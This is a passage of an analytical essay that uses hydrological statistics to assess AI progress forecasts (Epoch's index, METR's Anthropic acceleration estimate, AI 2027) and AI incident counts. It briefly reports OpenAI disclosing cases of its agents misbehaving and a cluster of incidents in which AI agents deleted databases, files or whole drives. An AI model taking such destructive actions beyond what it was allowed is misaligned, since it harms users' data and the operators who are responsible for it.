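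Hydrologists would first ask how much independent information 13 points contain. After removing the line, the correlation between each reasoning model's deviation and the next one's is only 0.03. By the formula used for the Nile, the effective sample size is

13 × (1 − 0.03)/(1 + 0.03) ≈ 12

That is reassuring, but a correlation estimated from 13 points has a standard error of about 0.28. The true value could easily be 0.5, which would reduce the effective sample size to about four.

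The evidence for a faster slope survives this. If all the points are independent, the gap between the two slopes is 5.9 standard errors. If both groups are worth only a third of their nominal size, it is still about 3.4. (The formula is strictly for averages, so this is approximate.)

The correlation also doesn't capture all of the dependence in the data. OpenAI made 10 of the 13 reasoning models, and some pairs, such as GPT-5 and GPT-5 Pro, are closely related. The forecast tests overlap too, and only three full six-month periods fit between June 2024, when the test of the index begins, and April 2026. Epoch's daily series contain hundreds of values but no more information than the releases behind them. Epoch partly allowed for this by checking whether the best curve changed when it removed a continuous block containing a tenth of the days.

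The size of the speed-up is much less certain than its existence, because it depends heavily on GPT-4. GPT-4 is the first point on the non-reasoning line, and its score was so high that no model beat it for almost a year. Without GPT-4, the slope of that line rises from 6.4 to 10.8 points a year, and reasoning models improve only 1.3 times as fast as non-reasoning models, instead of 2.2 times. GPT-4's score is also uncertain, with a 90% interval from 121 to 130.

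I wouldn't simply drop GPT-4, because the slow year after it was real. But a trend that starts at an outlier has the same problem as a compute forecast that starts at AlphaGo Zero. This problem affects the April study less because its data begin with GPT-3.5.

### A split chosen after the event

Epoch chose the reasoning split in 2026, when it already knew that reasoning models had done well. In June 2024 a forecaster had no reasoning models to fit a line to. The expanding-window test therefore shows at most that two lines predicted better than one after the first few reasoning models came out, not that anyone would have foreseen the change.

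Still, this split is more credible than a break found by searching through dates. It sorts models by how they work, and the new method is clearly connected to the benchmarks, since models that reason at length do better on hard mathematics. It therefore partly meets Koutsoyiannis and Montanari's demand for a mechanism. But the split can't separate the effects of several changes that, as Epoch notes, came within a few months of each other. Developers used more compute to run models, relied more on reinforcement learning and had models write out their reasoning.

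Non-reasoning models also improved quickly around that time, gaining 11 points in the year to February 2025, so reasoning may not explain the whole speed-up.

Popst, a commenter on the Alignment Forum, argues that the speed-up may be temporary, because developers are scaling up expensive methods from a very low starting point. Popst also points out that the index sped up at least 18 months before AI gave researchers much help with coding. This is a good argument against attributing the 2024 speed-up to AI-assisted research, though AI could have contributed to a later one.

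The speed-up in three of the four metrics is also weaker evidence than it sounds, because the three are closer to one or two independent tests. The Epoch index and the mathematics index both include OTIS Mock AIME and FrontierMath, and all three metrics depend heavily on mathematics and programming.

Several accelerating curves did about as well as the split on individual metrics, so Epoch couldn't determine a precise growth rate. The choice of curve matters for long forecasts. Extending the line for reasoning models gives a score of about 184 at the end of 2027, while a quadratic fitted to every model that led the index from GPT-4 to Fable 5 gives about 203. The difference is 16 months of progress at the recent rate. The quadratic fits these scores noticeably worse, which is a reason to prefer the line, but a curve's fit is a poor guide to what happens 18 months later.

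Two models released after the study provide a small further test. A line fitted to the reasoning records up to March 2026 predicts 159.4 for GPT-5.5 Pro in April, which scored 161.7, and 161.1 for Fable 5 in June, which scored 162.5. These forecasts are good, but a single line through all overall records since GPT-4 would have been only about one point worse.

### Mistaking a jump for a faster rate

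The split allows for both a jump and a steeper slope. OpenAI's 2018 estimate of compute growth probably included a one-time jump, so a forecast that extends that growth rate repeats the jump every year. A growth rate estimated from a capability index can have the same problem.

Suppose a score grows by 6 points a year and also jumps by 5 points halfway through a two-year record. Comparing the first and last points gives 8.5 points a year, because it spreads the jump over two years. A least-squares line gives an even higher rate, 9.75 points a year, because a jump of J points in the middle of a record lasting w years adds 1.5 × J/w to the slope. Two years after the record ends, the line's forecast is 8.75 points too high, which is almost a year and a half of progress at the true rate.

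A forecaster could have made this mistake at the end of 2024. The best score had risen from 130.0 in June to 142.7 in December, when OpenAI released o1, a rate of almost 26 points a year. Extending that rate for another year gives 168, but the best model in December 2025 scored 155.

A forecaster who treated the whole rise as a jump and expected growth to return to 6 points a year would have predicted 149, which was also wrong. The actual value fell between the two forecasts, as it would if o1 and its predecessor brought both a jump and a steeper slope. Epoch's two lines imply a jump of about 4.7 points in September 2024, or nearly nine months of progress at the old rate.

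### METR's estimate for Anthropic

METR later looked for a more recent speed-up, with access no outsider had had before. From August to October 2026, its staff worked at Anthropic for 11 weeks, reviewed internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. METR published its findings on November 5 in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, meaning tasks with a clear goal. It would not be surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3. The main public evidence is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the details:

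| Estimate | Speed compared with the baseline |
|---|---|
| Main estimate since October 2025 | 1.9 times |
| 95% interval for that estimate | 1.5 to 2.8 times |
| Range across other ways to analyse the data | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| With models from all developers | 1.4 times |

The baseline runs from March 2024 to October 2025, so it includes the arrival of reasoning models. A trend line fitted through that jump makes past progress look faster than it usually was, which would hide some of a later speed-up. But METR notes that progress in the baseline period may have been unusually slow, which would exaggerate the speed-up.

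Epoch's published scores allow a rough check. These slopes, in points a year, use only record-setting models and cover releases up to June 2026, while METR's data continue into the autumn and include unreleased models:

| Models | Baseline | Slope in baseline | Slope afterwards | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's | March 2024 – October 2025 | 13.2 | 18.5 | 1.4 |
| Anthropic's, without Fable 5 | March 2024 – October 2025 | 13.2 | 14.3 | 1.1 |
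| All developers' | March 2024 – October 2025 | 16.5 | 17.4 | 1.05 |
| All developers' | September 2024 – October 2025 | 12.7 | 17.4 | 1.4 |

(Anthropic's rows use its own records, which were often below the best score in the world.)

The last two rows differ only in whether the baseline includes the months before reasoning models. There is almost no speed-up if it includes those months and the jump that ended them, and a speed-up of about 1.4 times if it doesn't, a difference in slope of about 2.2 standard errors if the points are independent. I think the later start is better, because the question is whether progress has sped up since reasoning models arrived. But the result isn't strong, because it depends so much on the first few months of the baseline.

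In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) concedes that, looking only at Anthropic's public models, one can argue that there was a single step at Mythos and no other change in pace. The second row illustrates this point. Fable 5, a public model of the same class as Mythos, accounts for most of the speed-up in the first row. Mowshowitz argues that unreleased models rule out the single-step explanation because their scores keep rising faster than the old trend. Including them raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9, a small change compared with the interval, so they mainly help to show whether the change was a jump or a new slope.

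Part of Anthropic's speed-up may also come from catching up with competitors. In September 2025 its best model was three points behind GPT-5 on Epoch's index, and by June 2026 Fable 5 led, but a company can close a gap like that only once. METR offers two other reasons why the estimate falls to 1.4 when it includes other developers: Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors'. Whatever the reason, 1.4 is the better figure for forecasting the whole field, and 1.9 for forecasting Anthropic.

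METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the speed-up. It guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current speed-up, and that other factors probably mattered in late 2025. Scores up to now can't show whether a speed-up caused by AI would compound.

Readers can't check much of the case because Anthropic had the right to redact any information that wasn't public. METR reports that the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The missing material includes key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said it aimed to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". This reason is plausible, and METR could still publish its main conclusions, but outsiders have to take them partly on trust. METR acknowledges that criticising redactions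 could affect its future access to companies.

The estimate also affects real decisions. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models as of July 15 were low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. As in flood planning, a threshold that triggers extra precautions should allow for missed changes as well as false alarms.

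### A break in mathematics that needs no fine test

Some changes are too large for any of these choices to matter. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) ranked open problems in mathematics by how often papers mention them and checked when mathematicians or AI systems resolved them. Thirty-two of the top 100 were resolved in six months of 2026, more than from 1992 to 2025 combined. The previous record for a full year was four.

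A Poisson calculation gives the probability of such a result if nothing had changed. It assumes that problems fall independently of one another at a constant average rate. If the average number in six months is λ, the chance of exactly k is

λᵏe^(−λ) / k!

The total for 1992 to 2025 was at most 31 in 34 years, so λ is at most 0.46 per half-year. The chance of 32 or more in a given six months is then about 3 in 10⁴⁷. If the best previous year had been typical, λ would be 2 and the chance would still be about 2 in 10²⁷. djbinder studied these six months because so much had happened in them, but correcting for this makes no practical difference, since there are only 68 half-years from 1992 to 2025.

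Those probabilities are far too small to take literally, because the results weren't independent. A new method or model can solve many problems at once, and companies can hold results back and publish them together. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI released results on 372 open problems on a single day in October, after giving its model about 4,000.

Suppose the 32 solutions came from only five independent advances. With λ at 0.46, the chance of five or more events in six months is about 1 in 9,000. Allowing for the 68 half-years in which this could have happened raises the chance to a little under 1%. The assumption makes a change harder to detect, because it groups the recent solutions but counts each earlier one as a separate advance. Even so, a change in the process is by far the best explanation.

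The count also depends less on measurement choices than an index does, because a problem is either resolved or not and nobody has to choose a scale. The ranking, though, depends on which mentions are counted. If papers about the new solutions counted as mentions, they could have pushed recently solved problems into the top 100. Using only mentions from before 2026 would avoid this.

However, a forecaster can't use the calculation to predict how many problems will be solved next year. At most 68 of the 100 remain, so the same pace could last barely a year on this list. The remaining problems are probably harder on average, because solvers tend to finish the easier ones first. The 32 solutions are consistent with a one-time burst, in which solvers finished problems that had come within reach, and also with the start of a permanently higher rate that includes problems nobody has posed yet.

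A break in mathematics also doesn't imply one in every field. *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026), which METR published in August, looked for changes of slope in public discoveries. It found a sharp acceleration for software vulnerabilities, some acceleration for mathematical results, and nothing dramatic for optimizations. Most of the surge in mathematical results came in the months after that, so a field that shows little sign of a break can show a clear one soon afterwards.

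### One model seven months ahead

Software security is also where a single model looked most like a break in the trend. In *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (Epoch AI, June 2026), a review of the public evidence, Ho reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of trend in exploiting software flaws. The model's practical advantage in finding flaws was less clear.

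A single well-documented demonstration can establish that a capability exists. Someone who has to protect a hospital's computers doesn't need to know whether the trend has changed, because a model that can exploit the hospital's software is already a threat.

Mythos Preview's seven-month lead is much weaker evidence about the trend. Its significance depends on how far earlier models were from the trend line. If their standard deviation was two months, Mythos Preview is 3.5 standard deviations out, but if it was four months, the model is less than two out, which is unremarkable for a model that people studied because it seemed exceptional. A long gap between releases can also make steady improvement inside a company look sudden from outside.

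Even if the lead is real, it fits at least three different futures. This table shows how many months ahead of the old trend the best models would be:

| What happened | At release | Six months later | A year later |
|---|---|---|---|
| One unusually strong model, then a return to trend | 7 | 1 | 0 |
| A level shift | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Progress twice as fast from then on | 7 | 13 | 19 |

To distinguish these possibilities, forecasters need results from later models, preferably from several companies and on the same tests. A second model seven months ahead would be evidence against a fluke, but a faster rate would become clear only as the lead grew.

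The seven-month lead was also specific to one skill. On Epoch's broad index, Fable 5 was only about a month ahead of the line fitted to earlier reasoning models. A forecaster who applied the seven months to AI progress in general would have placed every milestone about half a year too early.

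## AI incident counts: separating more harm from more reporting

An AI incident enters a database only if somebody notices the harm, connects it to AI and publishes an account of it. The count can therefore rise because AI is doing more harm per use, because more people are using it, or because journalists are paying more attention. Hydrologists have a similar problem with floods that happened before anyone installed a gauge, and their methods for handling it transfer to AI better than most hydrological methods do.

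### What the databases count

The AI Incident Database, launched in 2020, collects cases in which an AI system allegedly caused harm or nearly did. Contributors submit news articles, court filings and other documents, and human editors decide what to include. Under the database's editorial guide, a later article about the same event usually counts as another report, not a new incident.

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly survey of the field, uses this database as its main source. The report gives 362 incidents for 2025, up from 233 in 2024. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025) put the 2024 figure 56% above that for 2023. The count therefore grew by about 55% in each of those two years, a rate that doubles it every 19 months. At that rate, the count for 2026 would be about 560.

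The yearly totals keep changing, however, because editors also add old events. Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, counts 108 new entries from November 2025 to January 2026, 109 from February to April, and 148 from May to July. From February to April, editors also searched news from the Balkans and south-eastern Europe for cases they had missed. One new entry is a fake video from 2023 of the Croatian footballer Luka Modrić. Someone who plots entries by date added will mistake the results of this search for a rise in incidents.

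The *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), is much larger and automated. It uses language models to sort clusters of news articles about AI. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* defines an *incident* as an event in which AI led to actual harm and a *hazard* as one that could plausibly lead to harm. Stanford HAI reports a peak of 435 incidents in January 2026. By December 5, the monitor listed about 19,660 incidents and hazards in total.

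Many of the hazards are just warnings. Of the 17 newest entries that day, 11 were hazards, including Tesla's plans for driverless cars and speeches by the head of MI6 and by an investor in Anthropic. Two of the 11 covered the same fall in the price of Bitcoin. The software adds articles to an event for only four days, so later coverage can appear as a separate event.

A third source, the MIT AI Incident Tracker, uses a language model to classify 1,600 entries from the AI Incident Database by cause, type and severity, as the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?* explains. Because the tracker isn't an independent count, a rise in both it and the AI Index is only one piece of evidence.

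### The published forecast

Few people have tried to forecast AI incident counts. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) notes that forecasting is established in other safety-critical fields, while work on AI incidents mostly studies patterns and causes.

Cebrian, Gómez and Fernández Llorca (2025) forecast monthly AI incidents and hazards to 2030 in *Supervision policies can shape long-term risk management in general-purpose AI models*. They applied exponential smoothing, which gives the most weight to recent observations, to the OECD's monthly totals from January 2018 to October 2024. Their worst case has more than 2,500 a month by 2030, their average case has around 1,000, and their best case has fewer than in 2024. They attribute the differences mainly to how strictly governments regulate AI.

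These scenarios have no probabilities attached, so they are not a forecast range. The gap between them is also an assumption, because the data can't be used to estimate how much regulation would reduce incidents. Growth slows sharply even in the worst case. Monthly totals rose from about 20 in 2018 to more than 500 in late 2023, or roughly 80% a year, whereas going from 500 to 2,500 by 2030 requires growth of only about 30% a year. Cebrian and colleagues may be right to expect slower growth, but they don't explain why it would slow even without effective regulation.

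A bigger problem is that the OECD changed its method in November 2024, a month after the forecast's data end. It replaced its older machine-learning classifier with language models and has been reclassifying old events to match. The old data peaked at 844 incidents and hazards in one month of early 2024. The highest month in Stanford HAI's newer chart is January 2026, with 435 incidents. Adding hazards in their usual proportion would raise that to about 690, still below the old peak. The forecast therefore can't be tested against the current series. Forecasters would need both classifiers applied to the same months, much as METR reran old models when it changed its tasks.

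### Use, harm and reporting

Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, point out that a raw count mixes three quantities. As an equation:

reports = use × incidents per use × chance that an incident is reported

Here is an invented example in which reports double while AI becomes safer:

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
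| Uses | 100 million | 250 million | × 2.5 |
| Incidents per million uses | 20 | 10 | × 0.5 |
| Actual incidents | 2,000 | 2,500 | × 1.25 |
| Chance of being reported | 5% | 8% | × 1.6 |
| Reports | 100 | 200 | × 2 |

The second row is useful to someone deciding whether to trust the product, but a hospital that treats the victims needs the third row, whose values are rising.

Separating the factors also improves a forecast, because they can't all keep growing. If the chance of being reported rises 1.6-fold every year, it reaches 100% in less than six years. After that, reports can grow only as fast as actual incidents, so their growth falls sharply from 100% a year to 25%, even though nothing has changed in how AI behaves.

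Small improvements in reporting can greatly increase incident counts because an incident must pass several stages to be counted. Mengesha and colleagues list six: someone must detect the harm, attribute it to AI, record it and report it, and the people running the database must then pick up the report and judge it to be within scope. If 80% of the incidents that reach each stage pass it, 26% are counted. Raising that rate to 90% brings the share counted to 53%, which roughly doubles the count even if the number of incidents stays the same.

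#### Chatbots and self-harm

Mengesha and colleagues tried to measure these factors for one kind of harm. They asked how often chatbots encouraged, or failed to discourage, suicidal thoughts or self-harm in conversations with US users who sought support:

| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant conversations | 4 million | 12 million | × 3 |
| Conversations with a harmful response | 2.4 million | 4 million | × 1.7 |
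| Harmful share | 60% | 33% | × 0.56 |
| Matching entries, AI Incident Database | 2 | 12 | × 6 |
| Matching entries, OECD monitor | 8 | 77 | × 9.6 |

By these estimates, each conversation became safer, although total harm still rose. Someone who saw only the last two rows would conclude that chatbots had become far more dangerous. If the database entries measured the same harm as the estimates, the chance of a harm being reported would have risen about 3.6-fold for the first database and almost sixfold for the second. They don't quite, because most entries concern deaths, lawsuits or general warnings, while the estimates count bad replies. Without duplicates and general warnings, the OECD's entries fall to one individual case in 2024 and three in 2025.

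The estimated improvement depends entirely on OpenAI's own published tests of how often its models gave undesired answers in difficult conversations about self-harm. From these results, Mengesha and colleagues estimated a harmful share of 60% until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October. They applied these figures to every company's chatbots. The whole estimated fall therefore comes from model updates in the last five months of 2025. A forecaster who expects the share to keep falling by 44% a year would be extrapolating a trend from what is closer to a level shift.

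They rate their confidence as medium. When they allowed each estimate of harm to be wrong by a factor of two and each estimate of use by a factor of 1.5, there was a 59% chance that use rose while harm per use fell, and a 10% chance that both rose. The remaining results were inconclusive.

### Driverless cars: a check against compulsory reports

California makes companies that test driverless cars report every collision within ten days and their total mileage every year. Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026) used these reports in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* to check how well the AI Incident Database tracks driverless-car collisions.

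The database tracks the state's collision reports poorly. From 2019 to early 2025, it had at most four driverless-car incidents a month, while the state had as many as 22 collisions. The correlation between the two series was 0.12, where 1 would be perfect agreement, and allowing for reporting delays raised it only to 0.20. Abraham and colleagues also ran the same change-point method on both series and found three breaks in the database and five in the state's reports. Only two coincided.

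This comparison is a little unfair because the database covers incidents outside California and doesn't try to include minor collisions. But it shows that a break in news-based counts is poor evidence of a break in the number of accidents.

The mileage reports also make it possible to calculate incidents per mile. The number of incidents in the database hardly changed from December 2020 to November 2024, while incidents per mile appeared to fall. Abraham and colleagues conclude that wider deployment, rather than worse driving, explains the incidents. Their explanation is plausible, but the fall could easily be due to chance (p = 0.27).

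Most AI harms have no measure of use equivalent to miles driven. For deepfakes, which are realistic fake images, video or audio of people, Abraham and colleagues used the popularity of eight GitHub software projects as a stand-in for use, and also adjusted for Google searches. After these adjustments, the break comes in March 2022, although raw counts surged only in 2023. They link the break to face-swapping tools such as Roop, but Roop came out in 2023, too late to have caused it. The March 2022 date may be due more to the stand-in than to anything that happened that month.

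The OECD instead divides the number of incidents by the number of news events about AI. This share has been stable according to *AI incidents analysis and trends* (2026), a conference talk about the OECD's incident monitor, but has fallen according to the monitor's home page. Dividing by news events removes some of the effect of growing media interest. The share doesn't measure safety, because a wave of articles about AI company profits would also reduce it.

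### Breaks in reporting

Hydrologists keep a history of each gauge, so that they know when someone moved it or changed the equipment. AI forecasters could do the same for incident counts, starting with these dates:

| Date | Change | Likely effect on public counts |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | OECD adopts language models | A different set of events qualifies |
| January 1, 2026 | California's reporting law takes effect | Small, because companies needn't publish their reports |
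| August 2, 2026 | EU can enforce its rules for general-purpose models | Small unless officials release reports |
| By October 2026 | OpenAI publishes 19 cases | A cluster from one company |
| January 2027 | New York's reporting law takes effect | Small, as in California |
| December 2027 and August 2028 | EU duties for high-risk systems begin | Possibly large, if officials release reports |

Media attention did not change on a single date, but it affects incident counts throughout the period. Daniel Atherton, an editor of the AI Incident Database, told Booth for *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms* (2026) that part of the rise in incidents reflects closer scrutiny by journalists.

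The new laws will probably change public counts less than one might expect. California's law took effect on January 1, according to ComplexDiscovery's *Stanford's 2026 AI Index highlights rapid growth and widening governance gaps*. It covers only a handful of leading developers and, as Mengesha and colleagues explain, applies to catastrophic harm, security breaches and loss of control over a model. In the EU, developers of the most capable general-purpose models must report serious incidents to the AI Office, but nobody has to publish those reports. The Commission has been able to fine these developers since August 2, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...* (The Next Web, August 2026). A separate reporting duty for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, could cover many more companies. The EU has postponed its rules for these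 systems to December 2027 and August 2028, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, July 2026).

Voluntary disclosure can have a much larger effect. By October 16, 2026, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents...* (October 2026). Most dated from May or June. A chart by publication date would seem to show a burst of misbehaviour in autumn, and a chart by company would make OpenAI look worse than a competitor that published nothing.

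A single disclosure can also dominate a database's total. In the self-harm study, a language model estimated how many people or conversations each database entry involved. The estimated total rose from two in 2024 to between 10,014 and 110,025 in 2025. Almost all the increase came from two entries, one based on OpenAI's statement about how many of its users show signs of suicidal thinking.

Reporting delays cause a different error. Driverless car incidents took an average of 170 days to reach the database, so counts for the latest months are always too low. Abraham and colleagues correct for this by estimating how many reports are still to come. Without such a correction, a forecaster will keep finding a false slowdown at the end of the series.

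### Old floods and perception thresholds

A river may have 50 years of gauge data and records of a few older floods that people described in newspapers or marked on a church wall. These older records are useful because large floods are rare. But people recorded those floods because they were large, so an engineer can't treat them like ordinary years of gauge data.

Bulletin 17C, the US flood guidelines that otherwise assume stationarity, handles this with *perception thresholds*. For each period, the engineer states how large a flood had to be for someone to record it. In gauged years the threshold is close to zero. In the nineteenth century it might be the flow that covers the town's bridge. If nobody recorded a flood in 1885, the engineer knows only that the flow that year was too low to cover the bridge, and the statistical method uses that upper limit.

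Suppose a flow of 1,000 cubic metres a second covers the bridge. The gauge has recorded one such flood in 50 years, and the newspaper reported one in the 100 years before that. The gauge record alone gives a yearly chance of 2%. Adding the old flood to the gauge record as one extra year gives two floods in 51 years, or almost 4%. Using the threshold lets us count all 100 earlier years, which gives two floods in 150 years, or 1.3%.

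The same approach would work for old AI incidents, though none of the main databases publishes thresholds of this kind. Here is an invented record of losses from AI-enabled fraud:

| | 2016–2019 | 2022–2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest loss that was sure to be reported | $10 million | $100,000 |
| Recorded incidents | 5 | 90 |
| Of these, incidents over $10 million | 4 | 6 |

The raw count rises 18-fold, but only the counts of frauds with losses over $10 million are comparable over time, and those rise from four to six. If the true rate had stayed the same, a split at least that uneven would happen about three times in four. So there is no good evidence that large frauds increased. The record doesn't show whether small ones did, because nobody was reliably counting them in 2016.

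For real incidents, a death is probably the best threshold to start with. When one of Uber's test cars killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, it made news around the world, and a similar death today would too. But a chatbot that invented a legal citation in 2018 would probably have gone unnoticed.

Whether an AI incident gets recorded depends on more than its size, so thresholds are harder to set than for a river. The fake video of Modrić went unrecorded for about three years, mainly because the coverage wasn't in English. An analyst may need separate thresholds for each language and type of harm. The AI Incident Database's editors have also changed what qualifies, using a "growing rule set". Even a death counts only if someone realizes that AI was involved, which is much easier with a driverless car than with a faulty medical recommendation.

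### Return periods when the risk is growing

The return period of an event is the average time between events of at least that size, if conditions stay the same. An event with a 1% chance each year has a return period of 100 years. This doesn't mean that it comes on schedule. The chance of at least one in 20 years is

1 − 0.99²⁰ = 18%

If the yearly chance changes, one has to multiply the chances of escaping the event in each year. Suppose that it starts at 1% and grows by 10% a year, to 1.1% in the second year, 1.21% in the third, and so on. Over 20 years, the chance of at least one event is

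1 − (1 − 0.01)(1 − 0.011)(1 − 0.0121) … (1 − 0.061) = 44%

| Years | Constant 1% | Starts at 1%, grows 10% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5% | 6% |
| 10 | 10% | 15% |
| 20 | 18% | 44% |
| 30 | 26% | 82% |

If the risk grows, an event is more likely than not within 22 years, compared with 69 years if the risk stays constant. It is a "100-year event" only in the first year. By year 20 the yearly chance is 6.1%, which would make it a 16-year event if conditions then stayed the same.

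If AI use grows by 10% a year and the danger per use stays the same, the yearly chance of a rare event also grows by about 10%. Chatbot use has grown much faster than that. Mengesha and colleagues estimate that weekly US chatbot users grew from 34 million to 243 million between January 2024 and December 2025. At that pace, incidents per use would have to fall by almost two-thirds every year to keep the total risk constant.

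It takes a long time to learn from experience which column is right. The probability of ten years without an event is 90% if the risk is constant and 85% if it is growing, so a quiet decade is almost no evidence either way. It is also weak evidence that the risk is small, because even with a yearly chance of 26%, ten quiet years would happen one time in 20.

### Estimating the largest events

Engineers often need to estimate the probability of a flood larger than any on record. One common approach, called *peaks over threshold*, uses every event above some high level and ignores the rest. This keeps more information than using only the largest event of each year, since a year can have two big floods.

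The engineer estimates how often events exceed the threshold u, then fits a curve to how far they exceed it. For a high enough threshold, a wide range of processes lead to roughly the same family of curves, the generalized Pareto distribution. If λ events a year exceed u, the yearly rate of events larger than x is

λ × (1 + ξ(x − u)/σ)^(−1/ξ)

σ sets the typical size of the excess. The shape ξ determines how quickly the largest events become rare. If ξ is negative, there is a maximum possible size. If it is positive, the tail is heavy, and events many times larger than usual remain possible. At 1 or above, the tail is so heavy that the theoretical average is infinite, and the average loss in the data will tend to rise as more events come in.

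For example, suppose that two AI incidents a year cause losses of more than $10 million, and that σ is also $10 million. The table shows how often a loss of more than $1 billion would occur:

| Shape ξ | Average time between billion-dollar losses |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | 2 million years |
| 0.5 | 1,300 years |
| 0.8 | 120 years |
| 1.0 | 50 years |

All four rows have the same number of incidents above $10 million, and the typical excess is similar. To choose between them, the analyst has to estimate ξ, whose standard error is roughly (1 + ξ)/√n for n incidents. Ten years of data at two incidents a year give n = 20, so if the true ξ is 0.5, the standard error is about 0.34. Moving ξ one standard error in either direction changes the estimated frequency from about once in a century to less than once in a million years.

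More data would reduce the uncertainty only slowly, because halving the standard error takes four times as many incidents, or another 30 years at this rate. Lowering the threshold would include more incidents, but the formula may not fit the smaller ones, and reporting is less complete for them. If small losses are missing from the data, large ones look more common than they are. The threshold for the curve should therefore be at least as high as the perception threshold.

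The method also assumes that all the events come from the same process. This assumption can fail, for instance on a river where melting snow causes most floods but hurricanes cause the largest. Hydrologists separate the two types when they can, and they can use climate models to simulate storms that haven't happened yet.

The types of AI incidents have changed within a few years. Systems that generate images, video or voices now account for around half of reported incidents, according to the MIT AI Risk Initiative, and the number of these incidents has risen dramatically since 2022. Atherton noticed a cluster of incidents in early 2026 in which AI agents deleted databases, files or whole drives. A curve fitted to losses from fake celebrity videos can't predict the damage from an agent that breaks into a power company, however many such videos there are. To predict that damage, forecasters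 need to estimate what the agent could do and how well the company could contain it.

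## AI 2027 and its successors: forecasts that model why the trend would change

Hydrologists who don't trust a river's record can turn to a climate model, which derives future rainfall from physics. The closest counterpart in AI forecasting is a model of AI research. If AI systems do a growing share of that research, progress should speed up, and a forecaster can try to calculate by how much before the speed-up appears in the data.

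The best-known forecasts of this kind come from the AI Futures Project. In April 2025 it published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over coding and then, during 2027, develops into superintelligence (AI far better than people at almost everything).

### The April 2025 model

*Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) estimates when a leading company would have a *superhuman coder*. It defines this as an AI that does the coding in AI research 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer. The company must also be able to run 30 copies of it per human engineer on 5% of its computing budget.

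Their first method extrapolates METR's time-horizon trend. It starts from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had an 80% horizon of 15 minutes, and assumes a doubling time of 4.5 months as of March 2025. This was a compromise between the doubling times in METR's data, which were about seven months since 2019 and 3.5 months since 2024. Lifland's central estimate of the horizon a superhuman coder would need was ten years of human work, while Jurkovic's was six weeks.

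They also had to decide whether the doubling time would change. Both gave a 10% chance that each doubling would take 10% longer than the last. They split most of the rest about evenly between a constant doubling time and one that shrinks by 10% with each doubling. These are the dates their central values imply, before any speed-up from AI doing research:

| Each doubling takes | Ten years of work needed | Six weeks of work needed |
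|---|---|---|
| 10% less time than the last | April 2028 | August 2027 |
| The same time | April 2031 | December 2028 |
| 10% more time than the last | March 2039 | February 2031 |

Lifland's version of the model had a median of August 2027, earlier than any date in the first column, mainly because it also assumed that AI would speed up research. Lifland expected a superhuman coder to make algorithms improve 8.5 times as fast, and Jurkovic expected 5.5 times. The model raised the speed gradually toward each forecaster's value.

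The code calculated intermediate research speeds wrongly. If research runs at 1.1 times its normal speed at the start and 8.5 times at the end, the speed halfway should be about 1.9 times normal, but the code gave 3.1. According to a note added in December 2025, the bug moved the median by about nine months.

The second method starts from the date when AI matches the best people on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks. It then adds time for each remaining gap, such as working in large codebases or without outside feedback. The sizes of the gaps are mostly guesses. For the feedback gap, Lifland, with help from a chatbot, multiplied several rough ranges and got an estimate of 0.8 to 45 months.

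In May 2025 Lifland revised the first method, and its median moved from August 2027 to February 2029. The largest change, a better treatment of diminishing returns to research, shifted the median by 13 months. The revision came within about a month of the original forecast and reflected hardly any new data about AI. Lifland's overall forecast, which also allowed for factors outside the models, already had a median of 2030 in April. The year in the scenario's title, 2027, was one of the most likely single years in that forecast but not its median.

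### A curve that becomes infinite

The shrinking doubling time has an odd consequence. Suppose the first doubling takes D months and each later one takes a fraction r of the time of the one before. Then n doublings take

D + Dr + Dr² + … + Drⁿ⁻¹ = D(1 − rⁿ)/(1 − r)

If r is less than 1, rⁿ shrinks toward zero as n grows, so infinitely many doublings take D/(1 − r) months. With D = 4.5 and r = 0.9, that is 45 months, so a curve that starts in March 2025 becomes infinite in December 2028.

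This makes the starting point almost irrelevant. From a horizon of 15 minutes, the curve reaches ten years of work in 37 months. If the best AI of March 2025 could only do tasks that take a person one second, the curve would take 42 months to get there. A starting horizon 900 times shorter delays the result by five months, compared with almost four years if the doubling time were constant.

An infinite horizon is a coherent idea. It means that an AI's success rate no longer drops below the chosen level, however long the task is. Lifland and Jurkovic argued that for people, the step from one-month to two-month projects is easier than the step from one day to two, because someone who can plan for a month has most of the skills needed for longer work. This is a decent reason to expect r to fall below 1 at some point, but it doesn't show when that would happen or that r would be 0.9.

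### titotal's critique and the reply

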